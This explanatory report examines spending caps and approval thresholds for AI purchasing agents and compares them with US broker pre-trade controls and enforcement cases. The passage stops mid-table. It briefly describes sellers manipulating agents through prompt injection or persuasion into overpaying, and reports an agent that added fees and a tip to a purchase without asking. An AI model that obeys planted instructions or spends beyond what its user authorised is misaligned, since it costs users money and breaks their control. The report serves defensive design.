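# Spending caps, credit limits and human approval thresholds for AI purchasing agents

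## How AI agents pay, and the limits that can be set on them

An AI purchasing agent is software that chooses and pays for goods or services on behalf of a person or firm. The user describes a purchase in ordinary language, and the agent searches, compares offers, fills a shopping cart and pays. Software has helped people search and compare for decades, but users used to make the payment themselves. When an agent pays, the user may learn of a purchase only from the receipt or card statement.

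Spending limits restrict how much can be lost when an AI agent's purchase goes wrong. They include caps on spending, caps on debt, and amounts above which the agent must wait for a person's approval. Such limits predate AI. For example, US securities brokers must run automatic credit and capital checks on customers' orders before those orders reach a market. Card payments also go through automatic checks. Because the large AI assistants let their agents pay by card, the limits on agents mostly rely on systems that banks and card networks built for human shoppers.

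### From request to clearing

Suppose a user asks an agent for running shoes under $150. Five parties besides the user handle the purchase. The agent provider, such as OpenAI or Google, runs the agent. The merchant sells the shoes, and its payment processor, such as Stripe or Adyen, takes card payments on its behalf. The card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the merchant's side and the issuer. The issuer is the bank or firm that gave the user the card, and it approves or declines each charge.

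Visa's developer documentation for Visa Intelligent Commerce, its agent programme, describes how a user links a card once, before any shopping. The user enters the card details, and the agent provider exchanges them with Visa for a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only in a defined setting. The card issuer may require proof of identity, such as a one-time code sent by text message. The user then registers a passkey, a cryptographic key that is stored on the user's device and can be unlocked with a fingerprint or face scan. If this registration fails, the agent provider must not create a purchase instruction (the record of what the user has agreed to buy) unless Visa has approved an exception for that kind of use.

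With the card in place, the agent turns the request into conditions (running shoes, the user's size, under $150) and searches. Suppose it finds a pair for $140, but at checkout the merchant adds $6 for delivery and $11.20 in sales tax, bringing the total to $157.20. The agent has to guess whether the user's $150 limit includes delivery and tax, or ask. Suppose it then finds a pair at another merchant for $125 with free delivery and $10 in tax, for a total of $135.

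How an agent pays depends on the product. In ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, the user sees the items, the total and the selected card, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the card network then issues a payment token with its own card number, security code and expiry date. The token works in the merchant's existing checkout, and neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real card number.

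The merchant passes the token and the amount to its payment processor, which sends an authorization request over the card network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the account is open, that enough credit or money is available, that the charge is within the card's limits and that nothing about it suggests fraud, and it responds within seconds. If it approves the charge, the issuer sets aside $135, but no money has moved yet.

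Clearing comes later, often when the shoes ship. The merchant sends the final amount along the same route, the issuer posts it to the user's account, and the banks settle with one another. The final amount can differ from the authorized one, for example when a hotel adds minibar charges to the bill. So when the issuer checks a limit at authorization, it is checking an amount that may still change.

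OpenAI cautioned users of its wallet that an approved payment does not necessarily mean the merchant has accepted the order, Hindustan Times reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay*. Both the agent and the user therefore have to check for the merchant's confirmation.

### Caps, credit limits and approval thresholds

A spending cap can apply to each purchase or to a total. A per-purchase cap limits what the agent may spend in one transaction. A $150 cap would block the $157.20 pair of shoes but allow the $135 pair. A total cap limits what the agent may spend in total over a period or a task. With a cap of $300 a month, the agent could buy the $135 pair twice but not a third time.

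A credit limit is the most that the user may owe at one time, and repayment frees it again. It does not cap total spending, though people often treat it as if it did. If a card has a $300 credit limit and its owner pays it off every Friday, an agent could spend $300 a week, or $1,200 in four weeks, without breaching the limit. A total cap of $300 a month would stop the agent in the first week. The credit limit mainly protects the issuer, which does not want to lend more than it will get back.

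An approval threshold is the amount above which a purchase needs a person's consent. With a threshold of $100, the $135 shoes wait for the user, while a $6 pair of laces goes through. The first version of ChatGPT Wallet in effect has a threshold of zero, so the user must approve every purchase.

Any spending limit can be hard or soft. A hard limit blocks the transaction, as when a card issuer declines a $157.20 charge on a card with a $150 cap. A soft limit triggers a warning that a person may override. For example, an app warns that a pair of shoes would take the month's spending past $300, and the user buys them anyway. Soft limits assume that someone is there to see the warning. When the agent shops alone, the provider has to decide whether the warning stops the purchase until the user answers, in which case it works as an approval threshold, or is only logged.

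Products for firms already combine these types of limit. Sunrate, a payments company, sells a virtual card (a card number without plastic) for AI agents. According to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*, the customer sets limits by amount, merchant category, currency, geography and period of validity. Sunrate's software then blocks or flags payments that break the rules and passes riskier ones to a person.

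### Four ways to misspend

An agent may misread the request. The $157.20 total is a mild case; buying trail shoes for a road runner, or the right shoes in a child's size, is worse. A per-purchase cap of $150 limits the loss from one such mistake to $150, but the agent can still buy the wrong shoes. Mastercard made the general point in its May 2026 report, *The race for intent, consent & control*, that credentials can be valid and yet out of line with what the user intended. An issuer that sees a valid token and an amount within the cap has little reason to decline.

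Amount limits work best against loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a payment. Software commonly retries a step that seems to have failed, so an agent that finds no order confirmation may pay again and again, each time well under the per-purchase cap. The total cap stops these payments at a known sum. Banning repeated payments would be a cruder remedy, since some tasks require them. PSM's *Mastercard представила інструмент для автоматизованих платежів ШІ-агентів*, a Ukrainian report on Mastercard's payment tool for business agents, describes a demonstration in which an agent planned an advertising campaign for a protein bar. The agent made nine payments to two suppliers, one for social media research and eight for images, all within one budget that the firm had approved beforehand.

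Manipulation is harder to contain. A dishonest seller can use prompt injection, planting text in a page or message that the agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction. Persuasion alone may be enough. Mastercard cited a viral TikTok video in which an agent agreed to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. The video is an anecdote, and controlled experiments on manipulated agents are better evidence, but it illustrates the limits of a cap. A $20 cap on groceries would have blocked the $400 sale but allowed the same loaf at $19. A seller who guesses the cap can set a price just below it.

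Finally, somebody may impersonate the agent, either by stealing its payment credential or by running other software under its name. A spending cap inside the agent's own program does not stop a thief who uses the credential without running that program, but a cap applied by the issuer or card network limits anyone who uses the credential. OpenAI took the second approach in Instant Checkout, its earlier shopping feature, where each payment token worked only for a specific amount at a specific merchant, so a stolen token was worth little. Identity checks address the rest of the problem. Visa requires agent providers to join a registry, which it uses to validate their agents' signatures.

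### What agents could buy by November 2026

In a "user-present" purchase, the user approves the finished cart, whereas in an unattended purchase, the user sets conditions beforehand and the agent pays when it finds a match. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, drew this distinction in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, when the company introduced Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what a user has authorized. In mid-November 2026, the best-known consumer assistants still relied heavily on user approval, while unattended purchases were available in a few narrower products and in trials.

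Before ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025, which let people buy without leaving a ChatGPT conversation. Merchants objected that too few of the shoppers it sent them bought anything, and OpenAI cut the feature back within about six months, according to Mastercard. In June 2026 Visa announced that it had embedded its payment network in ChatGPT. Its earlier attempts had covered a single retailer or a small group of them, Fortune (2026) reported, while this one could cover any merchant that accepts Visa. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* listed the available controls as spending caps, approval thresholds and merchant restrictions. However, Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) that the two companies did not yet know exactly what users would see.

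OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet in November without spending limits. The company promises a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The first release is only for US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, who use the wallet through OpenAI's personal agents, called dots. OpenAI expects users to later hand purchases over to the agents entirely, within limits on amounts, categories or periods, but these limits are only planned.

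Google already has spending caps in its product, but it is less clear how far they replace the user's approval. On 17 November it widened access to a task mode for its Gemini assistant, and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*, reported that US users can pay by card through Visa and Mastercard tokens. Newsroom America (2026), relaying Google's announcement, said that spending caps apply to these purchases. Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini Spark* that it had designed Spark, its always-on agent, to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money. In October, Infobae's *Google lanzó un carrito de compras con IA que reúne productos* (2026) described a further step, still in preparation, in which Spark would take a brand, a model and a maximum price, and buy without human intervention. Google has laid the technical groundwork by adding "Human Not Present"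 payments to its Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard it has donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association.

Other consumer services require the user's approval before a purchase. Shopify, whose software runs many online stores, lets a browser agent place an order after the buyer confirms it, according to *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026). Meta's agent, Muse, also presents the purchase for final approval.

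Mastercard went further on 17 September, when it rolled out an option that lets people give an agent a virtual card and allow it to buy online without checking in each time (Sataua, *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*, 2026). Cardholders can limit the amount, restrict the retailers or insist on approval. Mastercard's partner in that week's launch was Alchemy, a supplier of blockchain infrastructure (PYMNTS, *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments*, 2026).

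Much of the remaining activity consists of demonstrations, in which the agents did not always act alone. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Danske Bank complete AI payment* reports that in Denmark's first payment by an AI agent, a booking for a coffee tasting, the consumer approved the purchase beforehand with a passkey. *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments*, also from The Paypers, describes a later test in which an agent bought a cup of coffee on instructions the consumer had given in advance, which is closer to real delegation. The same article reports a pilot in Singapore of Agent Pay for Machines, Mastercard's tool for firms whose agents buy digital services. In the pilot, the firm defines the permitted purchases and the spending limits, and Mastercard's system enforces them at the point of payment. By October developers had early access to the tool, but no mass launch was in prospect.

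Agents accounted for about 0.4% of global e-commerce by volume and 0.2% by value, according to Mastercard's May report. If volume counts transactions, the average agent purchase is about half the size of the average online purchase. On the company's third-quarter earnings call, its chief executive, Michael Miebach, said it was still "early days" but that the number of agent transactions was rising week by week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*.

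Shoppers are also hesitant. In a survey of US and UK fashion shoppers commissioned by ACI Worldwide, a payments company, 7% would let an AI assistant buy without approval under conditions set in advance. Mastercard's report gives 9% for a similar question, from 26,000 respondents in 16 countries. In Canada, Mastercard found that 53% of people who already felt positive about AI shopping assistants were open to AI-assisted purchasing within pre-set preferences and budgets, according to Investing News Network's *Mastercard, Flybits and Rogers establish benchmark for secure, consumer-controlled agentic commerce*.

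## Credit and capital limits that US brokers must apply before a trade

US stock exchanges take orders only from their members, which must be registered brokers. Everyone else, including individual investors and hedge funds, has to trade through a broker. The broker sends the orders under its own market identifier, a code the exchange uses to recognize the broker, and is legally responsible for all trading under that code. It also carries the immediate financial risk of those orders, much as a card issuer does when a cardholder, or a cardholder's AI agent, buys something.

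In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule. It made automatic credit and capital checks compulsory for brokers, as part of a wider set of pre-trade controls. Brokers had to comply with most of the rule from July 2011. Enforcement cases under the rule have produced detailed accounts of how spending limits fail.

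### Orders that bypassed the broker

Before the rule, brokers gave customers electronic access to exchanges in several ways. Under direct market access, customers' orders passed through the broker's systems first. Under sponsored access, customers sent orders straight to the exchange using the broker's identifier. Some sponsored access had no order filtering, and traders called this "naked" access.

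Customers wanted this for faster trading, secrecy for their trading strategies, and lower commissions and fees (SEC, 2010). Brokers gained too, because they could pool many customers' orders under one identifier to qualify for exchanges' high-volume discounts. The SEC cited a press report of an estimate by Aite Group, a research firm, that naked access made up 38% of daily trading in US shares. That figure is uncertain, as Lime Brokerage, which supported tighter control, gave a range of 10% to 38% in its letter to the SEC.

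A broker that gave naked access could be unaware of what its customers were doing under its name, and some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls. The SEC gave the example of a faulty trading program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, for a total of $6,000 per order. If the broker takes two minutes to notice, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

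Smaller accidents had already happened. In 2009 Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after a broker trading through it far exceeded its credit limits. In 2008 erroneous orders from one market participant briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93%.

The rule ended naked access by requiring checks on every order. Nearly all of the 47 letters the SEC received on its draft supported that aim. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only unfiltered access, since ordinary brokerage seemed less risky. The SEC applied it to all of a broker's orders, including those for the broker's own account, because computer faults and typing errors occur there too. A fault in Knight Capital's own software later caused the largest loss described below.

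### Credit and capital thresholds

A broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for its own trading, and its software must reject any order that would exceed them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires thresholds "in the aggregate", so a limit on each order alone is not enough. Like a card's credit limit, these thresholds mainly protect the firm that sets them.

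The rule sets no specific amounts. The SEC expects a broker to look into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, record its decision, and keep checking whether the threshold still suits the customer. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq of answers the SEC's staff published in 2014, a broker should be able to explain why it chose a threshold, how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure, and how it monitors the amount. Where it makes sense, the broker must also set narrower limits, for example on a single security or industry. Commenters called this requirement vague and feared that a broker could break the rule by not dividing its limits finely enough. The SEC kept the wording and left the judgement to brokers.

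Much of the dispute over the draft was about what to count toward a customer's credit threshold. Suppose a customer with a $1 million threshold has already bought $500,000 of shares and has unfilled orders for another $400,000. It then sends an order for $200,000. If the broker counts only completed purchases, the new order brings the total to $700,000 and goes through. If the broker also counts unfilled orders, the total is $1.1 million and the software must reject the new order.

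The SEC chose to count orders toward a customer's limit because a fast program can build up a large exposure before the first reports of completed trades come back. One commenter had proposed that brokers count completed trades instead and cancel the remaining open orders once a customer exceeded its limit, but the broker would then act only after the breach.

Counting every order in full greatly overstates what a customer may end up owing when its trading strategy places many orders and completes few of them. The SEC therefore lets brokers discount open orders based on how likely they are to lead to a trade, provided that a reasonable model supports the discount and the broker keeps checking the model's accuracy. If one in ten of this customer's orders normally leads to a trade, its $400,000 of open orders would count as $40,000 and the new order as $20,000. The total would then be $560,000,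 and the order could go ahead.

Checking orders against a total also requires a view of all the orders. When the checks run separately at each exchange, no single check covers them all. In that case, the SEC allows a broker to divide the total into fixed shares. With a threshold of $1 million and five exchanges, the broker can set a limit of $200,000 at each. It may not raise the limit at one exchange just because the customer has spent nothing at the others, since it has to assume for each check that the customer has used up its allowance everywhere else. This method keeps the customer within the total, but it also blocks orders that the total would allow, such as a $300,000 order on one exchange from a customer with no other orders.

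A customer cannot exceed its threshold, but the broker can raise it. The staff answers allow this even after the threshold has blocked orders, as long as the broker follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons. The SEC also suggested early warnings as a customer nears its limit, which would give the broker time to decide whether to raise it before the software starts rejecting orders. According to the same answers, a threshold need only reflect orders for securities sent to exchanges and similar trading systems, so orders sent to dealers outside those systems do not reduce the amount the customer has left.

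### Checks for mistaken orders

An order can stay within a total limit and still be a mistake, so the rule also requires brokers to reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits or that look like duplicates. The SEC gave the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders cost $4,000, so a spending limit would allow or block both. Comparing the order's price with the current market price would catch the mistake.

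Duplicate orders are harder to judge, because a customer may well want to place the same order twice. Commenters warned that a check for them would block genuine orders, and one asked the SEC to drop it. The SEC kept the check but let brokers consider the type of customer, its trading patterns and its past orders. A broker for small investors can reasonably use different settings from a broker for high-speed trading firms.

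Brokers must apply price and size limits to each order or to orders sent over a short period. Limits over a short period can catch a faulty program that sends many orders that each look normal. Either check must happen before the order reaches the market. The SEC's staff rejected letting an excessive order through and then quickly trying to cancel it, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrived.

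### Permissions, reports and control of the settings

The rule also requires a broker to block orders for securities that it or its customer may not trade. If a broker is not qualified to deal in options, for instance, its software must refuse option orders. Only people and accounts the broker has approved may use its trading systems, and the SEC expects brokers to vet those people and verify their identity.

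The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report immediately after a trade, but they may take longer to look for fraud or manipulation. The reports also give the broker a more reliable measure of its exposure than its pre-trade estimates, which partly include orders that may never be executed.

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of all the checks. It may buy the software from another firm or use checks that an exchange runs, but only the broker may choose the settings. The supplier must be independent of the customer whose orders the software checks. Some commenters objected that customers' own tools could be just as effective. One warned that independent software would add delays and could ruin the business model of certain trading firms. The SEC replied that using customers' tools would in effect let customers police themselves. Customers may add stricter limits of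 their own, but the broker cannot rely on them.

Several commenters wanted exchanges to run some of the checks because exchanges could treat all incoming orders alike. The SEC welcomed extra checks by exchanges but kept the responsibility with brokers. It made one exception to brokers' exclusive control of the checks, for customers that are themselves registered brokers. Such a customer may know the person behind a trade better than the broker connecting it to the exchange, because the connecting broker may see only a pooled account. The connecting broker may therefore assign specific regulatory checks, such as surveillance for insider trading, to the customer by written contract after a thorough review. It cannot assign the credit and capital thresholds, and it remains responsible for the checks it assigns.

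The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Some commenters wanted the chief risk officer or an outside firm to sign instead. The SEC insisted on the chief executive because it wanted the most senior manager to be accountable for the controls.

### Knight Capital: a limit that stopped nothing

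Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. It used software called a router to split large orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In July 2012 Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

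The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a marker that had once switched this function on. When orders carrying the marker arrived on 1 August 2012, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started the old function. That function had originally counted the shares it bought and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the eighth server kept sending orders after the original ones were complete.

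In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would hardly have helped.

Knight had set a maximum position of $2 million for the internal account where the unwanted trades collected, but it had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second that morning, so a working connection could have stopped the software almost at once.

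Knight relied on people to do this instead. Senior staff saw positions growing in the account when the market opened, but their monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, displayed no limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Staff had no written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. While searching for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 automatic emails pointing to an error in the router, but Knight had not set these up as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

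The rule was already in force, and Knight had reviewed its controls under it. The reviewers mostly listed the existing checks and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router failed. The chief executive signed the yearly certificate in March 2012, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices. Knight fixed that fault but did not consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. It agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

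### Merrill Lynch: a limit too high to matter

Merrill Lynch's limits were connected, but they were so high that they rarely blocked an order. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm's orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. For one stock, Merrill Lynch allowed up to 5 million shares per order. About 79,000 shares of that stock traded on a normal day, according to Fox Business' *Merrill Lynch to Pay $12.5 Million Fine for Mini-Flash Crashes*, so an order more than 60 times the normal daily volume could have passed.

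*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, an article on SEC Actions, a website that follows the regulator's cases, reports that senior managers of Merrill Lynch's business units had chosen many of the thresholds. In July 2011, most orders from the unit that traded shares for institutions had a limit of $250 million each and a share limit of between 5 million and 25 million.

An order far below such limits can still do harm, as an error in the shares of Anadarko, an oil company, showed. Shortly before the market closed, a trader worried that part of a large sell order was stuck in the firm's system and entered another order to sell 150,000 shares, using an aggressive trading strategy. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second of trading, Markets Media reported. At the earlier price, the second order was worth about $13.5 million, a small fraction of $250 million, and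 it was well below 5 million shares. A limit tied to the stock's usual volume, or to what the market could absorb in the time left, would have been more useful than a large round number.

Merrill Lynch replied that in most cases the exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades and that it knew of no client who had been harmed. Cancelling trades lessens the damage but does not show that the limits worked, and it is possible only when someone can undo the trade. It can also be partial: the exchanges cancelled the Anadarko trades at or below $87.56 but left trades at slightly higher prices in place. Merrill Lynch paid the SEC $12.5 million, at the time the largest fine under the rule. Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) announced a separate penalty for breaches of the same rule and of the exchanges' own supervision rules.

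### Wedbush: settings in the customers' hands

Wedbush Securities, a Los Angeles broker, was one of the largest providers of market access in the United States. About 50 customer firms with sponsored access traded an average of 10 billion shares a month under its name. Some of these firms had hundreds or thousands of traders. The SEC (2014) found that about 80% of the firms used trading platforms that they owned or leased from someone other than Wedbush, so most of their orders did not pass through Wedbush's risk systems.

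The customers could change or switch off the risk settings on these platforms, and some did so without Wedbush's knowledge. The settings that the SEC described blocked illegal short sales (sales of borrowed shares, which a broker must first make sure it can borrow), wash trades (in which the same person is on both sides) and certain orders that may pass over better prices elsewhere. These settings did not concern credit limits, but a spending limit that the spender can edit would have the same weakness.

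In April 2011, shortly before brokers had to comply with the rule, Wedbush learned from an exchange that one of its largest customers was sending a kind of order that Wedbush had not authorized. A manager told the platform provider to close the route the customer was using but did not close it herself. Wedbush had no way to prevent the customer from opening a similar route, and in November it found that the customer had done so.

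Before the rule took effect, Wedbush collected emails from many platform providers saying that it had exclusive control of the settings. Wedbush did not have that control, and it had no contracts with the providers because the customers leased the platforms. Providers later demonstrated settings to Wedbush with test orders, but the demonstrations did not cover the settings actually in use for each customer, and Wedbush kept no records that would have revealed a later change.

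It also knew little about who was trading. It ran background checks on the heads of its customer firms but generally not on their traders. In 2009 and 2010, two of the firms passed their access on to a trader in Latvia, who used it in a scheme that involved breaking into other people's accounts and manipulating the market.

Wedbush had a financial reason to be lenient, because two executives in charge of the controls received bonuses based partly on their division's profits, which depended largely on how much customers traded. Giving the broker exclusive control prevents customers from setting their own limits, but the broker still has an interest in setting generous ones. The SEC (2014) announced that Wedbush had admitted wrongdoing and paid $2.44 million.

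### What inspectors still find

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises US brokers, publishes its inspectors' findings under the rule. Its lists for 2025 and 2026 are nearly identical, and many of the faults resemble those of a decade earlier. FINRA does not report how many firms each finding applies to, so the lists do not show how common the faults are.

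Some firms still set thresholds that do not suit their business. In the 2026 edition of *Market Access Rule*, FINRA faults firms for setting unreasonable limits on capital, credit and erroneous orders, and for failing to document why their limits are reasonable. Some set price and size limits without considering how much of a security normally trades or how long the market needs to recover after a large order. Merrill Lynch made a similar mistake. FINRA recommends checks based on average daily volume, particularly for securities that trade little.

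Other firms have sensible limits but undermine them. They raise a threshold during the day without approval or a recorded reason, or leave a temporary increase in place. Some firms run several separate control systems and never add up a customer's activity across them. Others exempt certain types of order from their price checks. In 2012, Knight's cap on order prices did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders that started its runaway trading were in that group.

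Some brokers also still let others set their limits. In the 2025 edition of *Market Access Rule*, FINRA gave the example of firms that let an electronic trading system decide the limits on their bond orders. The 2026 edition adds exchanges and is no longer confined to bonds. FINRA also criticises firms that rely on a supplier's checks without understanding how they work. A broker may buy the software but must choose the limits itself.

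FINRA's advice on soft limits is more detailed than anything in the rule. A soft limit triggers a warning that stops an order until an employee releases it. FINRA advises firms to have a written procedure for deciding whether to release the order, and the employee should record the reason for releasing it. A supervisor should then review those reasons separately. In 2026 FINRA added that firms should train traders on when to release these orders.

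## Which parts of the broker rule fit purchasing agents, and who should enforce the limit

The Market Access Rule covers securities orders, not shopping. Two recent papers apply it to AI trading agents. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes software that writes a broker's capital and price limits as fixed logical rules. If the agent proposes a trade above the limit, a mathematical proof fails and the software rejects the order. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) takes a broader principle from the rule: the part of a system that chooses trades must not be able to change the limits, and separate software with fixed rules must check each order.

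The table below extends the comparison to purchases. It is original to this report, not taken from a regulator or card network, and its last column is a judgement.

| Broker rule | Counterpart for a purchasing agent | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or capital threshold on the total | Total cap | Well, if one party counts all the agent's purchases |
| Limit on order size | Per-purchase cap | Well for the amount, poorly for the price, since most goods have no single market price |
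| Duplicate-order check | Duplicate-purchase check | Partly, since people often buy the same thing twice on purpose |
| Block on restricted securities | Blocked merchants or product categories | Partly, since one merchant may sell both wanted and unwanted goods |
| Access for authorized persons only | Agent registration | Partly, since registration shows who runs the agent but not what the user asked for |
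| Immediate post-trade reports | Purchase alerts | Well in timing, but the user may not read them |
| Yearly review and chief executive's certificate | None | No equivalent duty |

### Matching the elements

The amount limits are the easiest to apply to purchasing agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats them as part of what a trading agent has permission to do, not as part of its trading strategy. Besides limits on order value and total exposure, it includes a limit on the number of orders in a given period, which purchasing agents could also use. With only a total cap of $300, a faulty agent could make the same $2 payment 150 times, but a limit of five purchases a day would block the sixth.

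Google's payment protocol, AP2, has a rule against duplicate purchases. It relies on mandates, which are signed, machine-readable records of what a user allows an agent to buy and pay. An open mandate sets conditions for future purchases. Under *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent may not present an open mandate again unless it has received a rejection for the previous attempt. This separates a retry after a failed payment from a second purchase. However, the rule binds the shopping agent, which the same document treats as a potential attacker, so merchants and wallets would be wise to keep their own record of used mandates.

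Merchant and category blocks are less precise than a broker's block on one company's shares, which covers exactly those shares. Mastercard lets users restrict its agent tokens by merchant and product category, according to iProUP's *Mastercard da un nuevo paso para que la IA pueda comprar*. A user who allows an agent to buy from a supermarket may also be allowing it to buy gift cards, which a thief can spend elsewhere.

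The law firm Freshfields (2026) notes that some payment schemes admit only registered agents. This requirement resembles the broker's duty to approve the people who use its systems. Registration helps against impersonators, but a registered agent can still misread a request or fall for a seller's tricks.

Purchase alerts tell users about a payment soon after it happens. Fortune (2026) reported that the virtual card Robinhood, a US broker, offers for AI agents can notify users of purchases above a chosen amount. Such a threshold reduces the number of alerts, but users then get none for a series of small payments. Brokers must report every trade to staff whose job is to watch for problems, whereas a shopper may be asleep when an alert arrives.

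The broker rule's yearly certificate has no counterpart for purchasing agents. The closest is a framework for bank examiners that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, announced in its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework puts autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. However, it creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

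A yearly certificate might not suit AI agents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, reports that the OCC doubts whether a test at one point in time is enough for systems that change with model updates or new prompts. An agent that passes in January may behave differently after an update in February, so a review after each major change would be more useful.

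### Where the analogy breaks down

A broker controls the limits because it carries the immediate financial risk, but when an agent overspends, the user usually pays. Robinhood's help page *Agentic Credit Card* tells cardholders that they alone are responsible for their agent's transactions. The card issuer has little reason to enforce a $300 monthly cap, and it earns fees when the user spends more. The user should therefore choose the cap. The SEC objected to customers policing themselves, and here that objection applies to the agent rather than the user.

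The broker rule also protects other traders, who can lose money when a faulty program moves prices. One shopper's agent rarely affects anyone else, but many agents running on the same AI model can make the same mistake at once. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends that financial firms set a ceiling for all such agents combined as well as for each one. If a model update led a million shopping agents to waste $20 each, every user might stay within their cap while the total loss reached $20 million. An agent provider or card network could notice a pattern that no single user could see.

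Goods are also harder to check than shares. A broker can compare an order with the current market price, and one share of a company is as good as another of the same class. Peter Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) describes how OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist, including a $3 priority fee and a $3 tip, without asking first. A $50 cap would have allowed this purchase, and the eggs would have been unwanted even at a fair price.

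Undoing a mistaken purchase also differs from undoing a mistaken trade. A broker can often sell unwanted shares within minutes, at a loss that depends on the price. Knight Capital lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. A shopper may get all the money back through a return or a card dispute, or none of it if the purchase was, say, a non-refundable ticket. Some payment executives told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that they already see more returns and more fraud with agents' purchases than with people's. A badly chosen cap costs less when some payments can be reversed, but a cap is still needed.

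A spending cap can limit losses more reliably for purchases than for trades. A shopper who pays once for a pair of shoes usually cannot lose more than the price, so a $300 total cap also limits the loss to about $300. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) gives an example with options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. When an agent drops the half of a paired position that protects against large losses, the maximum loss rises from $400 to $9,900, but the altered order can still pass a limit on its size. Purchases that commit the user to later payments, such as phone contracts, are an exception because the first charge may be only a small part of the cost.

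The law requires brokers to run their checks, while caps on purchasing agents are mostly product features. Robinhood's own policy requires a monthly limit if the user turns off approval for each purchase, and ChatGPT Wallet launched without caps. Developers of trading agents often leave limits out as well. Wang and Saxena found that only 10 of 22 systems able to place options orders enforced a pre-trade limit outside the AI model. A broker must still check any order that goes to an exchange.

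*Useful Is Not Governable*, a Substack essay by meelod, makes a more general case against the analogy. It argues that trading programs do a few easily measured things, whereas AI agents can act in many ways, may use their tools correctly for the wrong goal, and may change when their model does. The first point matters less for purchasing agents, because much of the harm they can do can be measured in money. The other two apply fully. The essay still recommends using finance as a source of questions, such as who is responsible for each limit and what happens after a failure.

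Other researchers have proposed a standard for AI agents, called ARS, that draws on escrow, performance bonds, margin requirements and clearinghouses (Fortune, 2026). Escrow, for example, would hold the money until the shoes arrived, which would help when a fake shop charges a price within the cap and never delivers. These tools determine who bears a loss, while caps limit its size, so a payment system could use both.

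### Who can enforce the limit

The SEC's broker rule puts one firm in charge of the limits. A purchasing agent's limit could be enforced in at least six places, which differ in how much of the purchase is visible there. The entries below describe typical arrangements, but products vary.

| Where the limit is | What is visible there | Can it block a purchase? | Could a manipulated agent change it? |
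|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's written instructions | Amount, merchant, items and purpose; running total only if the agent has a record | Only if the agent follows them | It can ignore them |
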